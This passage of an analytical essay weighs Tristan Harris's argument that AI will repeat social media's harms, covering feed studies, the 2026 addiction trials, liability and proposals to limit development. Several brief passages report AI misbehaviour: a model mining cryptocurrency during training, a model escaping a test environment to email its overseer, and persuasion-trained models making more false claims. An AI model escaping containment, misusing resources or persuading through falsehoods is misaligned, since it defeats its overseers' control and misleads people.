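People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms, which supports Harris's premise that ranking holds attention. But they didn't become less hostile to the other party or less extreme in their views.

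Critics doubted how much the null results proved. *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, but Do They?* (Bagchi et al., 2024) pointed out that Meta had introduced 63 emergency changes to Facebook's news feed around the election, so for part of the experiment the comparison group's algorithm showed less misinformation than usual. Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as an independent observer, praised the research but called it "independence by permission", because Meta controlled the data and the academics depended on its staff.

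Another limit is that three months with a different feed in 2020 couldn't undo any effects of the participants' years on these platforms, or the ways politicians and journalists had already adapted to what spreads on them.

Newer experiments show that feeds can change political attitudes. *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers without needing the company's permission. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, some people saw fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and others saw more. Feelings towards the other party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale among those who saw fewer such posts, and cooled by about the same amount among those who saw more. The researchers compared this to about three years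 of change in such feelings in the United States. The effect is striking for ten days, but the study didn't show that it would last or keep growing.

In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions on several issues, but their dislike of the other party didn't change significantly. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following the activists they had found through it. This may help explain why Meta's experiments found so little, since they also removed an algorithm that people had used for years.

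These results make it plausible that social media contributes to polarisation, but not that it is the main cause. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) found in *Greater Internet Use Is Not Associated with Faster Growth in Political Polarization* that polarisation had grown most among the oldest Americans, who used the internet least.

### YouTube and extremism

Harris told senators that YouTube tilted its users towards "crazytown". His evidence included a study by the investigative group Bellingcat, in which more than half of a set of fascist activists credited the internet with their conversion. But they meant the internet as a whole, and a study of people who became fascists can't show how many others saw the same recommendations and ignored them.

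Larger studies mostly contradict him. *Examining the Consumption of Radical Content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2021) followed the browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019 and found no evidence that recommendations systematically drove people to far-right videos. *Subscriptions and External Links Help Drive Resentful Users to Alternative and Extremist YouTube Channels* (Chen et al., 2023) tracked 1,181 people in 2020. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already held strong racial or gender resentments, and YouTube rarely recommended such channels to people who didn't subscribe to similar ones. YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019, so this study can't show what the algorithm did before then.

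*Auditing YouTube's Recommendation System* (2023) gives Harris some support. Haroon and colleagues trained 100,000 automated accounts to imitate users with different politics, then followed the recommendations. Problematic channels became more common as the accounts followed more recommendations, especially for those with very right-wing histories, but never made up more than a few percent of the total. The accounts also accepted whatever came next, as people choosing their own videos would not. In *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects* (2025), Liu and colleagues gave nearly 9,000 people deliberately slanted recommendations, and the participants' opinions barely changed.

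### The trials of 2026

US law protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so people suing over addiction have focused on the platforms' design. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction trial* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports on the first such case to reach a verdict. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as KGM, said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Her lawyers said endless feeds, autoplay and notifications had caused an addiction that worsened her mental health. Meta blamed her turbulent home life, and YouTube said she had averaged about a minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of short videos.

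On 25 March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It assigned Meta 70% of the responsibility, awarded KGM $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. The judge refused to order a new trial, and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

Later test cases have mostly ended in settlements. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled with both plaintiffs in the second Los Angeles trial around the start of jury selection. Snap's settlement then ended the trial, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

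In March a jury in New Mexico's case against Meta found that the company had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times, and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million in total. In August a judge sitting without a jury ruled in the same case that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the rights of the general public, and ordered the company to pay $567 million more, mostly for treatment. Meta has said it will appeal, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

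In the largest case, a coalition of states accused Meta of designing features that drove compulsive use and of misleading the public about the risks. Meta denied the allegations but settled in the second week of the trial, so there was no verdict. It will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and $5 billion more if other major platforms adopt similar protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). Michigan Public's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) puts Meta's profit for the previous quarter at around $16 billion. At that rate, the settlement will take between 2% and 3% of Meta's profit each year.

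### What a verdict can establish

The Los Angeles jury had to decide, on the evidence the parties presented, whether negligence by Meta and YouTube was a "substantial factor" in harming one woman. In a US civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. Nine of the 12 jurors had to agree, and two consistently dissented. A company can be a substantial factor in one person's illness even if its product has no measurable effect on the average teenager, just as a drug can injure one patient and help most others.

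The New Mexico jury's 75,000 violations are even further from a medical finding, because a child could count towards the total without having become ill. Huamani and Ortutay write that the jury determined Meta harms children's mental health. But to count violations, jurors were told to work out how many people under 18 had used the platforms because Meta hadn't properly informed them of the alleged risks, or would have stayed away if it had.

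The judge did rule on the cause of the state's youth mental health crisis, but used a legal definition. Under New Mexico's standard jury instruction, a cause must be a significant link to the harm but "need not be the only explanation". Three of Meta's experts had testified that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental illness. The judge found their approach too restrictive and preferred the state's witnesses, who the judge thought had considered the evidence as a whole. The judge also wrote that, even without the estimates of how many young people social media had made ill, Meta's design practices would very probably increase anxiety and depression. That may be a sensible basis for ordering a company to change its product, because harm can continue while a court waits for proof. But here the judge, like Harris, inferred the harm from the design, and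 researchers dispute the size of that harm.

### A verdict on each harm

| Harm | Evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive use by some teenagers | Well supported | Meta's research describes both the behaviour and the features that encourage it |
| Recommending children to predators | Well supported | Meta recorded it in internal tests |
| Teenage mental illness | Contested | Experiments find small average benefits from quitting, mostly among adults |
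| Political polarisation | Contested | Reordering X feeds changed people's feelings, but changes to Facebook and Instagram didn't |
| Radicalisation by recommendation | Weak | Most viewers of extremist channels already held extreme views or subscribed to similar channels |

Harris was therefore right about what the companies were trying to maximise, but too confident about how this affected society. His claim that the harms form one system with one cause is the weakest, because the evidence differs so much from one harm to the next.

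### Rivalry or the business model

Even where the evidence of harm is strong, it doesn't show that competition caused the harm. None of these experiments compared a platform that had rivals with one that didn't. A company that sells advertising earns more from an extra hour of a user's attention whether that hour comes from a competitor or from sleep, so a monopoly would want it too.

Facebook's early history points the same way. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared American colleges that Facebook reached at different times between 2004 and 2006. It found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, most likely because students compared themselves unfavourably with others at their college. Facebook had no news feed for nearly all of that period and no Like button until 2009. If the estimate is right,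 some of the harm came before most of the features that Harris attributes to the race.

Competition probably made some products worse. YouTube launched Shorts in 2020, after TikTok's endless feed of short videos became popular, and Instagram introduced its own version the same year. This looks like the copying that Harris described to the Senate, though it doesn't show how much harm the copies added. The New Mexico judge accepted that competition limits what Meta can do alone, and said the remedy shouldn't make Meta's platforms uncompetitive. But the judge treated the other companies as additional sources of harm and made no finding that they had forced Meta to act as it did.

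The states' settlement is the best evidence for Harris on this point. Teenagers on Facebook and Instagram will have a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift. The limit falls to one hour if other platforms agree to similar terms, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Meta agreed to a stricter limit and a larger payment if its rivals accept similar restraints, as a company would if it feared losing users to them. But Meta had another reason to want those terms, because they put public pressure on YouTube, TikTok and Snap, and it agreed to the two-hour limit without waiting for any of them.

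## Where the comparison with social media holds and where it fails

Harris may be right that competition made social media harmful. To conclude that it will make AI harmful too, he needs a reason to think that AI resembles social media in the ways that matter. Philosophers have developed useful standards for judging arguments from analogy like this one.

### How to test an analogy

In an argument from analogy, someone observes that two things are alike in some ways and concludes that a further feature of one also belongs to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who observed in 1785 that other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes as Earth does, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to conclude that they might also have inhabitants.

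The similarities Reid cited were real, but he had no explanation of how they produced life. In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a stricter standard for analogies. In the familiar case, the shared features must be causally connected to the feature being inferred. There must also be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause operates in the new case, and the two cases mustn't differ in any essential property.

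Critics think this is too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because lightning resembled laboratory electricity in 12 other ways. He knew of no causal link between those similarities and the attraction. A difference can also be essential to one argument and irrelevant to another.

Paul Bartha's 2010 version deals with both problems. The arguer first explains how the known features are connected to the result in the familiar case, which identifies the features the argument depends on. The arguer then checks whether the new case has all of those features and ignores any other differences, however striking.

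Some analogies show only that an idea deserves investigation, while others are meant to show that it is probably true. Tristan Harris wants to draw the stronger conclusion from the comparison with social media. In an interview with the writer Sam Harris on the podcast Making Sense (2026), he said of social media that "literally everything that we said was going to happen happened", and he argued that people can predict AI's effects the same way, by looking at the incentives.

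In his account of social media, a platform earns more by holding attention, and features that work on impulse hold more of it. A platform that forgoes them loses to its rivals, the people it harms can't make it compensate them, and laws come too late to help. Whether the same causes apply to AI depends on which danger he is trying to predict. A chatbot that makes a teenager dependent and a system that escapes from its developers' computers are dangerous for almost entirely different reasons.

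### Where AI resembles social media

Companies in both industries lose ground to rivals when they show restraint. A platform without infinite scroll loses users' time to one that has it, and an AI company that holds back a model gives up users, investment and training data. The evidence for this is better in AI. None of the experiments on social media compared platforms with and without rivals, whereas Anthropic has said in writing that it weakened its promise to pause because competitors might continue. This part of the argument about AI therefore doesn't depend on the comparison with social media, which mainly makes it easier to understand.

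In both industries, people who never chose the product suffer some of the harm. Someone who has never opened a chatbot can lose her savings to a criminal who has cloned her grandson's voice. The company that supplied the software has little financial reason to prevent the next scam unless a court makes it compensate her. Companies in both industries neglect this harm because they don't pay for it, so the comparison is close here.

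The law also tends to arrive late. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, a 2026 podcast episode, Harris recalls telling Raskin in 2013 that social media needed a trial like those of the tobacco companies. That took 13 years. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he saw the pattern of social media repeating in AI. He said his generation had been promised that unregulated social media would bring freedom and prosperity, and that social media companies now spend hundreds of millions of dollars on efforts to stop people from interfering.

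But lawmakers have moved faster on some harms from AI than they did on social media. Harris says in the podcast episode that 45 US states have addressed sexually explicit deepfakes and that nine have introduced bills to restrict legal personhood for AI. Memories of social media may be one reason. If so, the precedent will predict the course of AI less accurately as more people act on its lessons, and Harris would presumably welcome that.

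The comparison with social media holds best for consumer chatbots. Camille Carlton, CHT's policy director, says the race to attention has become a race to intimacy. Chatbots speak in the first person and display an ellipsis as if they were thinking. They are available at any hour and validate users' beliefs even when this is bad for them. According to Carlton, leading investors and companies openly describe a "magical data feedback loop", in which intimate conversations continually improve the product.

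A chatbot company that charges a flat monthly fee has a less direct incentive than a social media platform to keep people using its product. The platform can sell more advertising for every extra hour someone spends on it, but the chatbot company earns nothing directly from that hour and has to pay for the computing. It gains only if the conversation supplies useful data or makes the user less likely to cancel. Those gains still give it a real reason to encourage dependence, and that reason would become much stronger if the chatbot carried advertising.

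### The same history, a different remedy

In *Let’s Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders identified five features that had made social media harmful and that they also saw in AI: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolisation. They predicted that there would be pressure to add advertising to AI.

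Most of these fit chatbots well. People have learned to scroll past advertisements in search results, but they would struggle to tell whether a chatbot recommended a toaster because it was good or because the manufacturer had paid. Advertisers pay more to reach people they know a lot about, and an assistant that helps run someone's life needs information about nearly every part of it. That information also makes the assistant hard to leave.

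The comparison is weaker for virality, because a conversation with a chatbot is usually private. AI mostly adds to the virality of social media by making fake content and fake people easy to produce. Schneier and Sanders cite researchers at Indiana University who found more than 1,100 Twitter accounts that appeared to be using ChatGPT.

Their argument does well on Bartha's test, since they explain how each feature did harm on social media and how it could do so again. But it covers less than Harris's. They focus on what companies will do with their power over people and don't discuss loss of control.

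Harris disagrees most with Schneier and Sanders about competition. He blames the harm on rivalry between companies, while they blame it on too little competition. They call antitrust law the government's biggest source of leverage over technology companies. They also want people to be able to move their data between services and the government to build its own AI tools. If Harris is right, breaking up the large AI companies could create more competitors with more reason to hurry. Antitrust law could also hinder an agreement among rivals to slow down.

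So people can draw nearly opposite lessons from the history of social media, and they need evidence about AI to choose between them. Some of Schneier and Sanders's proposals would help whichever lesson is right. If users could easily take their chat history to a competitor, a company would gain less by capturing them as teenagers, and would have less reason to rush out an unsafe product to reach them first.

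Schneier and Sanders thought it wasn't too late to act on AI, and saw this as "one big difference" from social media. They were still hopeful in December 2025. The Berkman Klein Center's *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* (2025) summarises an essay in which they wrote that choices made that year by executives, politicians and citizens might determine whether AI helped or damaged democracy.

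### Where AI differs

Harris himself says AI companies can't repay their investors as social media companies did. He told Making Sense that neither $20 monthly subscriptions nor advertising would cover the money and debt they had taken on. He thinks they can do so only by replacing human workers, in a labour economy he valued at $50 trillion. He gave no calculation, but if he is right, the main incentive in AI is to sell employers a substitute for their staff, and holding users' attention is secondary.

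Harris explains where this leads with an analogy that doesn't come from the critique of social media. He uses the "intelligence curse", an idea Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine based on the resource curse in economics. A government that gets most of its income from oil or diamonds has less reason to educate its people or listen to them, because it doesn't need their work or their taxes. Drago and Laine fear that governments will treat citizens the same way once AI produces most of a country's wealth.

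AI also involves rivalry between states. Many people in Washington fear what China would do if it built superintelligence first, whereas no government thought its survival depended on having the most popular social media app. Sam Harris said people find this argument the hardest to escape. Tristan Harris agreed that America had won the race to build social media, but said it had built a psychological bazooka, turned it round and "blown off our own brain". He argued that the real race is over who governs technology best.

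His reply shows that a country can win a technological race and end up worse off, but it doesn't address the fear of domination. A government could accept everything he says about social media and still prefer damaging its own society to living at the mercy of a rival. Later in the interview he gave a better answer, which doesn't depend on the comparison with social media. The Chinese Communist Party cares above all about staying in control, so it has its own reason to avoid an AI that nobody can control, and each country loses if the other makes a fatal mistake.

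CHT has a simpler reply when the regulation covers consumer products. Carlton points out that most AI bills in state legislatures deal with products like chatbots, and asks how a chatbot helps America in a race with China.

Another difference is that social media harms people only when somebody uses it. An unreleased version of Instagram couldn't have made anyone anxious, but an AI system that can write code and use a network can do damage while its developers are still training it. Harris cites a model at the Chinese company Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency during training. This difference doesn't apply to manipulative chatbots, which also need users, but it is critical for loss of control, because a company's haste could cause a disaster even if the public never used its product.

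Social media also did its damage gradually, so people could correct some of it. Researchers had time to study it, and YouTube could change its recommendations after journalists exposed them. Raskin, whom Harris quotes, calls getting AI wrong "the last mistake we ever get to make". If that is true, social media is a poor guide to what will happen with AI, because the harm would be sudden and people couldn't correct it.

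However, the same difference strengthens the lesson Harris and Raskin took from social media, which was to act before a technology becomes entangled with society. Waiting is a worse policy when mistakes are permanent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another analogy that a difference strengthens. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple life might exist on Mars. The argument is stronger for Mars 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer, even though a warmer planet is less like Antarctica.

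The last difference, which counts against Harris, is that AI executives could themselves be victims of a catastrophe. Harris replies that leaders in a nuclear standoff can trust one another a little, because each knows the other wants to live. But an AI executive who thinks somebody will build the dangerous system anyway can tell himself that stopping would change nothing. Harris adds that such an executive might even prefer to build it himself, so that "the end of the world has your logo on it."

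The point about inevitability is plausible and doesn't assume that executives think in unusual ways. An executive who is certain his rivals will be reckless is in the same position as a lab in the two-lab example that expects the other to hurry. The claim that executives have "subconsciously" accepted the end of the world is much weaker. Harris's main evidence is a remark he attributes to Elon Musk, that Musk would rather be around to see superhuman AI than not. Executives may also carry on because they think the risk is small, or smaller in their hands than in a competitor's.

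### Nuclear weapons, medicines and aircraft

The Center for Humane Technology has never compared AI to social media alone. In the *New York Times*, Harari and colleagues compared AI to aircraft, medicines and laboratory viruses, and Harris and Raskin have often compared it to nuclear weapons. *The AI Roadmap*, the center's policy report that the podcast episode discusses, still uses aviation and medicine as models for safety rules.

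| Comparison | Where it fits AI | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Companies can test a product on a few people before selling it to millions | A medicine has a few approved uses, but people can use a chatbot for almost anything |
| Aircraft | Passengers can't inspect the machine, so they depend on outside regulators | Engineers understand the physics and have long accident records |
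| Nuclear weapons | States compete for an advantage that could destroy them all | A warhead can't make decisions, and nobody sells one to the public |
| Laboratory viruses | An accident before release can spread beyond anyone's control | No mass market rewards a laboratory for making a virus more capable |

Viruses are the best analogy for losing control of AI, but Harari and colleagues made little use of it, writing only that biotech laboratories can't release new viruses to impress shareholders. Governments also regulate how laboratories store and handle dangerous viruses, because the danger begins before any release.

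In 2023, Harris and Raskin compared the public release of AI to testing nuclear weapons above ground. The test ban treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. It reduced the public's exposure to fallout, but the United States and the Soviet Union went on developing new weapons for decades. Slowing the public release of AI could similarly protect people without stopping the race to develop it.

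In his TED talk, Harris argued that countries can stop a race that seems inevitable, citing the test ban, their cooperation to protect the ozone layer, and their restraint in editing inheritable human genes. In the podcast episode from later that year, Harris and Raskin discussed cobalt bombs and blinding lasers, which countries know how to build but have chosen not to. These cases show that humanity sometimes turns down a technology. But countries gave up little military power by forgoing blinding lasers, and industry found substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. A company that gave up its most capable AI, by contrast, could lose its whole business.

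On Making Sense, Tristan Harris also likened AI to the Y2K bug, since both expose weaknesses across society. Sam Harris called it an unhappy precedent, because many level-headed people in technology feared that computers would fail at the start of 2000, and then almost nothing happened. He suspected that people who dismiss the dangers of AI have this case in mind. But programmers had spent years fixing the fault, so the warnings may have helped prevent the failures. Tristan Harris replied with evidence about AI, including the Alibaba model and research on lost entry-level jobs. That is a better answer than another analogy, because comparisons matter less as direct evidence accumulates.

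### What liability can and can't do

Liability is the remedy that carries over most naturally from social media to AI. If companies neglect harm to others because they don't pay for it, a law that makes them pay should change their behaviour. The Center for Humane Technology's *Policy in Action* proposes a law that would define AI as a product, which would make developers responsible for unsafe designs and inadequate warnings. Developers who met certain standards for managing risk would get limited protection from liability.

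The definition matters because some companies dispute it. In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, Character.AI argued that its chatbot's words were protected speech. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a summary of the nonprofit's model legislation for US states, says that courts are unsure whether AI models are products, even when the harm is catastrophic.

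Courts often settle such questions by analogy. In a British case from 1932, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses as an example, the House of Lords found a manufacturer liable to a woman made ill by a dead snail in her ginger beer. The manufacturer could foresee that carelessness might hurt someone, and she had no chance to examine the contents. British judges later extended the principle to a badly repaired lift, but not to a crane that injured a workman who already knew it was defective.

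A chatbot user resembles the woman with the ginger beer, since she can't inspect the model. A company might reply that its warnings put the user in the workman's position. The victim of a voice-cloning scam received no warning, but a court would also have to decide how much blame belongs to the scammer.

Liability works best when the company can afford to pay the damages. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, and a safety measure would reduce its chance of causing a disaster by one percentage point. Suppose also that courts always award full damages, up to everything the company owns. Liability then gives the company a reason to spend at most $1 billion on the measure, even if the disaster would do far more than $100 billion in harm.

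| Damage from the disaster | Most that society should spend on the measure | Most that liability would lead the company to spend |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Human extinction | Far more | Nothing |

The company has exactly the right incentive to prevent the two smaller disasters. For the $10 trillion disaster, it has only a hundredth of the incentive it should have, because $100 billion in damages would bankrupt it and it can't lose more than that. After human extinction, there would be no court to award damages and nobody to receive them.

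Compulsory insurance would raise the limit, but insurers can go bankrupt too. CHT's staff cite nuclear power as an industry that accepts outside safety checks. US law has capped nuclear operators' liability for accidents since 1957, and the government relies on licensing and inspection to keep reactors safe. Preventing the worst disasters requires rules that apply before anything goes wrong.

CHT's offer of protection for responsible developers is a step in that direction, because it gives them a reason to follow such rules. But the protection could also leave victims with less compensation if the rules are too weak, so it matters a great deal who writes them.

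In *The Economist*, Harris hoped that liability would make companies take safety more seriously during development as well as after release. Liability could do this for any harm that companies expect to survive and pay for. Pete Furlong, CHT's senior policy analyst, calls clear accountability the foundation for the other changes CHT wants, and Carlton says no single solution will be enough. On *Making Sense*, Harris admitted that the interventions in CHT's roadmap were "much smaller relative to the problems" he had been describing.

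### What slower release can and can't do

Slower release protects users and the people they might harm. A company can find a fault with a thousand testers instead of a hundred million customers, and everyone else gets time to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws wasn't safe to release to the public. It gave the model to companies such as Microsoft, which could use it to find weaknesses in their own software. This was close to what Harris and Raskin had asked for in 2023, and it shows that slower release can help even with quite dangerous abilities.

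Slower release can't prevent incidents that happen during testing. Harris told Making Sense that the same model had broken out of a restricted test environment and emailed the engineer who was supposed to be overseeing it, while he was eating a sandwich in a park.

Companies also use models they haven't released, and can have them write code and run experiments for their successors. The 2023 proposal would have let companies do this as fast as they liked. If that work had gone wrong, people outside the company would have had less warning than if they had been using the model themselves.

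Some of CHT's other proposals would affect work inside the companies. Carlton wants developers to show that a product is safe before selling it, with independent oversight, because they "can't grade their own homework." Testing before release could expose a dangerous ability, but only after the company had built it. Furlong wants legal protection for whistleblowers, which could help earlier because employees can report dangers in systems the public doesn't know about. Both measures depend on somebody having the power to stop the work.

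### From slower release to limits on development

Harris's experience with social media seems to have delayed his concern about AI risk. He told Making Sense that at an effective altruism conference in about 2015, he was frustrated that people were obsessed with AI, which he considered a "virtual risk", while ignoring social media, what he saw as the runaway AI that already existed. He now says he was "really wrong". In his TED talk, he admitted that he used to be very sceptical when friends talked about AI systems that scheme or lie.

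In his defence, the AI of 2015 was far from able to do what those people feared. But he had treated concern about future AI as a distraction from social media, when both could be dangerous. This is fairly direct evidence that his focus on social media led him to misread the risk, at least for a time. The remedies he proposes have changed along with his view of the danger.

| Date | What Harris or CHT asked for | What it would mainly change |
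|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Slower public release, liability, checks on who gets a model | How companies release AI |
| May 2024 | Liability with meaningful financial losses | What harm costs companies |
| April 2025 | Product liability, limits on AI companions for children, whistleblower protection | Products, and secrecy inside companies |
| Late 2025 | No uncontrollable superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe | What companies build |
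| 2026 | International limits, a ban on closed-loop self-improvement, testing before release | What companies build and release |

The change was gradual. Harris had said as early as May 2023 that he was open to slowing some development, and CHT has kept most of its earlier proposals. The major addition is a limit on what developers may do inside a laboratory. Harris wants to outlaw closed-loop self-improvement, in which someone presses a button and the AI runs its own experiments and rewrites itself repeatedly, and to jail anyone who does it. Prison would deter an executive whose company is already too indebted to fear damages, but like damages, it can be imposed only if courts still exist.

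Other groups have worked out similar limits in more detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous AI research and cap the computation used to train a model. Inspectors would verify the cap by tracking AI chips. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Both proposals would restrict work that Harris said in 2023 could continue at full speed.

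Harris's hopes for an agreement now depend on the fear that everyone could lose the AI race, which had no equivalent in social media. He told Democracy Now! in October 2026 that the race changes once that fear exceeds the fear of losing to a rival. In the two-platform example, the most that either company stood to lose was some profit. Fear of a shared catastrophe is part of the nuclear comparison, and it gives AI companies and governments a motive to cooperate that Facebook and YouTube never had.

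Harris thinks this motive could be enough by itself. He told Making Sense that if world leaders, investors and executives all knew how AI models had misbehaved, they would change course even without a treaty. He cited the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which India and Pakistan kept through several wars, as an example of enemies cooperating for their own safety. But India suspended the treaty in 2025, after a terrorist attack in Kashmir. By contrast, *An International Agreement* makes verification a key part of its plan because the parties don't trust each other. Even if fear makes two governments want to stop, each still has to find out whether the other has stopped.

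## How the warnings of 2023 have turned out

Harris and Raskin made several predictions in *The AI Dilemma* that can now be checked. Some had dates, some described things that had already begun, and a few were worded so loosely that almost any outcome would fit. The fairest way to judge them is to take the pair's own words from March 2023, decide what would count as each prediction coming true, and compare that with what had happened by December 2026.

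### Elections and persuasion

Raskin's boldest claim was that "2024 will be the last human election." He and Harris meant that people would still run for office, but as figureheads, and the side with more computing power would win. Bots would spend years building relationships with voters in order to persuade them.

The first presidential election that could prove him wrong is in 2028, since the United States has held only midterms since 2024. Even then the claim will be hard to test, because a campaign with more computing power will usually have more money too. Convincing confirmation would require a result that only AI persuasion could explain, and the 2024 elections offered little sign of one coming. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found that half of the deepfakes weren't meant to deceive anyone. People could have made most of the deceptive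 ones cheaply without AI.

Researchers know more about persuasion itself. Raskin said existing technology was enough to build AlphaPersuade, his imagined system "better than any known human at persuasion". For the prediction to come true, someone would have to train an AI to persuade and show that it beat the most persuasive people.

Experiments published in 2025 partly supported the warnings. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the cases where there was a difference. Without those facts, it did about as well as people. The human debaters were ordinary volunteers, though, and a trial lawyer might have done better.

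Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) came closer to Raskin's idea in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 different models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, but tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. This is evidence against the "perfectly personalized narratives" that Harris warned of in the talk. The most persuasive models won people over by making many factual claims, and more of those claims were false than with less persuasive models.

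In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could persuade voters. Before the 2024 election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland the effects were around ten points.

These are large effects for one conversation, but the participants had agreed to have it. If a chatbot changes one vote in 25 and a campaign gets 5% of its opponent's supporters to talk to it, the campaign wins over 0.2% of those supporters, and the opponent can do the same. Computing power lets campaigns hold these conversations cheaply, but they still have to get voters to take part. A companion that people already talk to every day would be much better placed to persuade them, which is why Raskin connected AlphaPersuade to the race to intimacy.

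### Cloned voices and identity checks

"This is the year that all content-based verification breaks," Raskin said in 2023. He meant checks that rely on how people look or sound, or on a picture of their documents. If he was right, by the end of that year banks would have had to abandon such checks, or fraudsters would have been routinely getting past them.

The technology became good enough to fool people. *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that listeners took a cloned voice for the same person as the original about 80% of the time. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call in which his colleagues were all deepfakes. But institutions didn't act as if verification had collapsed. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a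 Federal Reserve conference that it terrified him that some banks still accepted a customer's voice as proof of identity. Raskin correctly identified the weakness, but he got the year wrong and exaggerated when he said "all".

His prediction about scams was safer. He described a caller who records a child's voice, clones it from three seconds of audio and rings the parents for a social security number. He said criminals had begun doing something similar within a week of the pair thinking of it. Criminals had already used a cloned voice to steal about $243,000 from a British energy company in 2019, but now anyone could use one to steal from an ordinary family.

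Nobody knows how common these scams are, partly because victims can't tell how the caller produced the voice. In The Diary Of CEO's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), Harris describes a call from a friend's mother, who had just heard her daughter crying and saying that someone was holding her hostage. He immediately concluded that it was an AI scam. He may well have been right, but criminals ran the same fraud before voice cloning existed, with an accomplice sobbing in the background.

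### Software flaws and AI that improves AI

Raskin told the audience that he had pasted code from an email server into GPT and asked it to find a weakness and write a program to exploit it. GPT quickly produced one that worked. Harris later listed "automated exploitation of code" among the harms to expect. This warning would come true if AI found flaws that people had missed and attackers used AI against real targets.

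AI has since been used both to find software flaws and to carry out cyberattacks. Harris told The Diary Of A CEO that AI systems had found 15 previously unexploited flaws in public software over the summer of 2025. In *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and a few of the attacks succeeded. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld an even more capable model from the public.

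The talk's slogan that AI makes stronger AI rested on early research into models that wrote their own training data or sped up code. AI now contributes noticeably to building its successors, which confirms the slogan. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up part of the code used to train Gemini, the model AlphaEvolve itself ran on, cutting Gemini's training time by 1%. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

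Raskin also said that this would put progress on a "double exponential" curve. An exponential quantity might double at every step (2, 4, 8, 16), while a double exponential one might square itself (2, 4, 16, 256). Checking which curve AI is on requires a measure of progress, which the pair never specified.

They were more precise about mathematics. Professional forecasters predicted in 2021 that AI would score 52% on a set of competition math problems after four years, but it passed 50% in less than one. Raskin expected it to reach "probably 100%" in 2023. OpenAI's o1 model scored about 95% in September 2024, so his forecast was roughly a year early but much closer than the professionals' forecast.

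### China as a follower

Harris's claim that China wasn't releasing large language models to its own people stopped being true within six months. At the end of August 2023 Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to everyone in China with the government's approval.

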